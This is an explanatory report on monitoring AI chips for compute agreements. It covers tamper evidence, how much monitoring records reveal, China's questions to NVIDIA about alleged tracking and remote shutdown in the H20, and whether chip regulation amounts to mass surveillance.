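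A state may well be able to compromise one chip, but Ansari considers it implausible that even a state could open and alter thousands individually. If the cheating involved many chips, inspectors who examined a random sample would have a good chance of finding traces of it. Ansari regards sabotage in the supply chain as the more serious threat, because it can affect a whole production run without anyone having to open the finished chips.

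Tamper evidence suits the verifier better than the operator. A verifier that discovers after a month that a monitor has been sending false readings can still demand an explanation and check other records. But if the monitor has been sending out the operator's model weights, discovering the leak doesn't make them secret again. The operator therefore needs protections that prevent leaks, such as diodes and shielding, even if seals are enough for the verifier.

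### What honest records can reveal

A monitor can reveal confidential information even when it works as agreed. According to War on the Rocks, a series of summary reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip outages could reveal how reliable a country's computing is. An overseer could learn more by combining these records with satellite images, job advertisements and research papers. The compute ledger proposed for AI companies could also expose confidential information, because a public report every two weeks might show competitors when a company had started a large training run.

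Old data may still be sensitive, since analysts may later have better tools. Cankaya treats this as an advantage for verification, because an operator cannot predict which tricks future software will detect in old records. It also means that the operator cannot know the full risk of sharing data at the time. Even when the verifier receives only hashes, their number and timing reveal something about activity at the site.

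The War on the Rocks article proposes "filterability" as a requirement. Monitoring should separate the answer about compliance from all other information. A report that no run exceeded the limit this month would do this better than a daily record of power use. The inspected party should also be able to check what the overseer collected, kept and disclosed. The article describes this approach as unproven against a hostile state.

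### China's questions about the H20

China has already challenged the American chip maker NVIDIA over features like these. NVIDIA made its H20 chip for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. In April 2025 the US began requiring a license to sell the chip to China, and in July it allowed sales to resume. About two weeks later, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over concerns that the H20 could be tracked and turned off remotely (Fortune, 2025).

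TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025) quotes the Chinese regulator's reasons for summoning NVIDIA. US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and the regulator said US experts had revealed that NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technology was already "mature". The regulator asked NVIDIA for an explanation and supporting documents. An NVIDIA spokesperson told CTV News, in *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*, that the company's chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

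The regulator's statement contained no technical evidence of a backdoor. NVIDIA denied that there was one, but China has no reliable way to confirm that a foreign chip is free of hidden functions.

NVIDIA has since openly developed a way to locate its chips. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes an optional software update that customers would install themselves and that estimates a chip's location from communication delays with NVIDIA's servers. By December 2026, NVIDIA would require some AI data centers outside the US to use a tracking tool, The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) reports. An announced tool is different from a hidden backdoor and does not show that the H20 had one. But a government that already suspected NVIDIA may find its assurances less convincing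 now that tracking is compulsory for some customers.

Chinese officials have also been cautious about a more powerful chip, the H200, which President Trump in December 2025 allowed NVIDIA to sell to China. The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that NVIDIA is selling only small amounts there because the Chinese government has been slow to approve purchases. Security may be only one reason, since China also wants its companies to buy domestic chips.

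A monitor that only reports is probably easier for a state to accept than one that can also switch a chip off. Ansari calls remote shutdown politically speculative because it would give the few countries that control chip production power over all the others. Ansari also notes that the IAEA cannot remotely disable a nuclear facility. One remedy is to require several governments to approve a shutdown, but nobody has worked out such a system in detail. Cankaya's plan avoids part of the dispute because each state would rely on its own computers to check the evidence.

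### Does chip monitoring amount to mass surveillance?

Some critics compared Plan A's chip rules to an "Orwellian dystopia". *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, responds that the rules would apply to a few large companies. Chip factories, data centers and buyers of AI chips would have to register and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell chips, and sites that train models would publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs. The post compares this to US rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which place duties on factories and pharmacies and have not turned the country into a surveillance state.

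Phones and laptops would not need a license. An H100 costs about $40,000, so a cheaper device does not contain one. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which nobody could assemble in secret. If production of consumer devices were on course to roughly double, however, Plan A might cap it or require chips that cannot train AI. The post also accepts that a ban on training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would be a real loss of freedom.

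This is a good answer to the fear that inspectors would search people's homes and devices, but it does less to address privacy inside the large data centers, which process the conversations of hundreds of millions of people. Inspectors could check that a site runs only approved models without anyone reading those conversations. But Cankaya's broader plan also covers forbidden uses. Even if the inspection software released only a verdict, the participating governments would decide what to forbid, and they could later add political activity to the list.

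According to the post, AI companies already monitor conversations. OpenAI staff debated whether to report a user to the police months before that user killed eight people in Canada. Plan A would instead require consumer AI services to keep no user data. This would make it hard to rerun past requests, because reruns need the original data.

Ansari's review also notes that a corrupt or oppressive government could misuse a chip registry, and that large AI companies could use their influence over the rules to keep out competitors. As algorithms improve, developers need fewer chips to reach the same capability, so to keep controlling that capability, a regulator would have to lower the threshold for monitoring and cover more, smaller sites. Ansari cites Puri's warning that thresholds low enough to block attacks using small models would disrupt many harmless academic and business projects.
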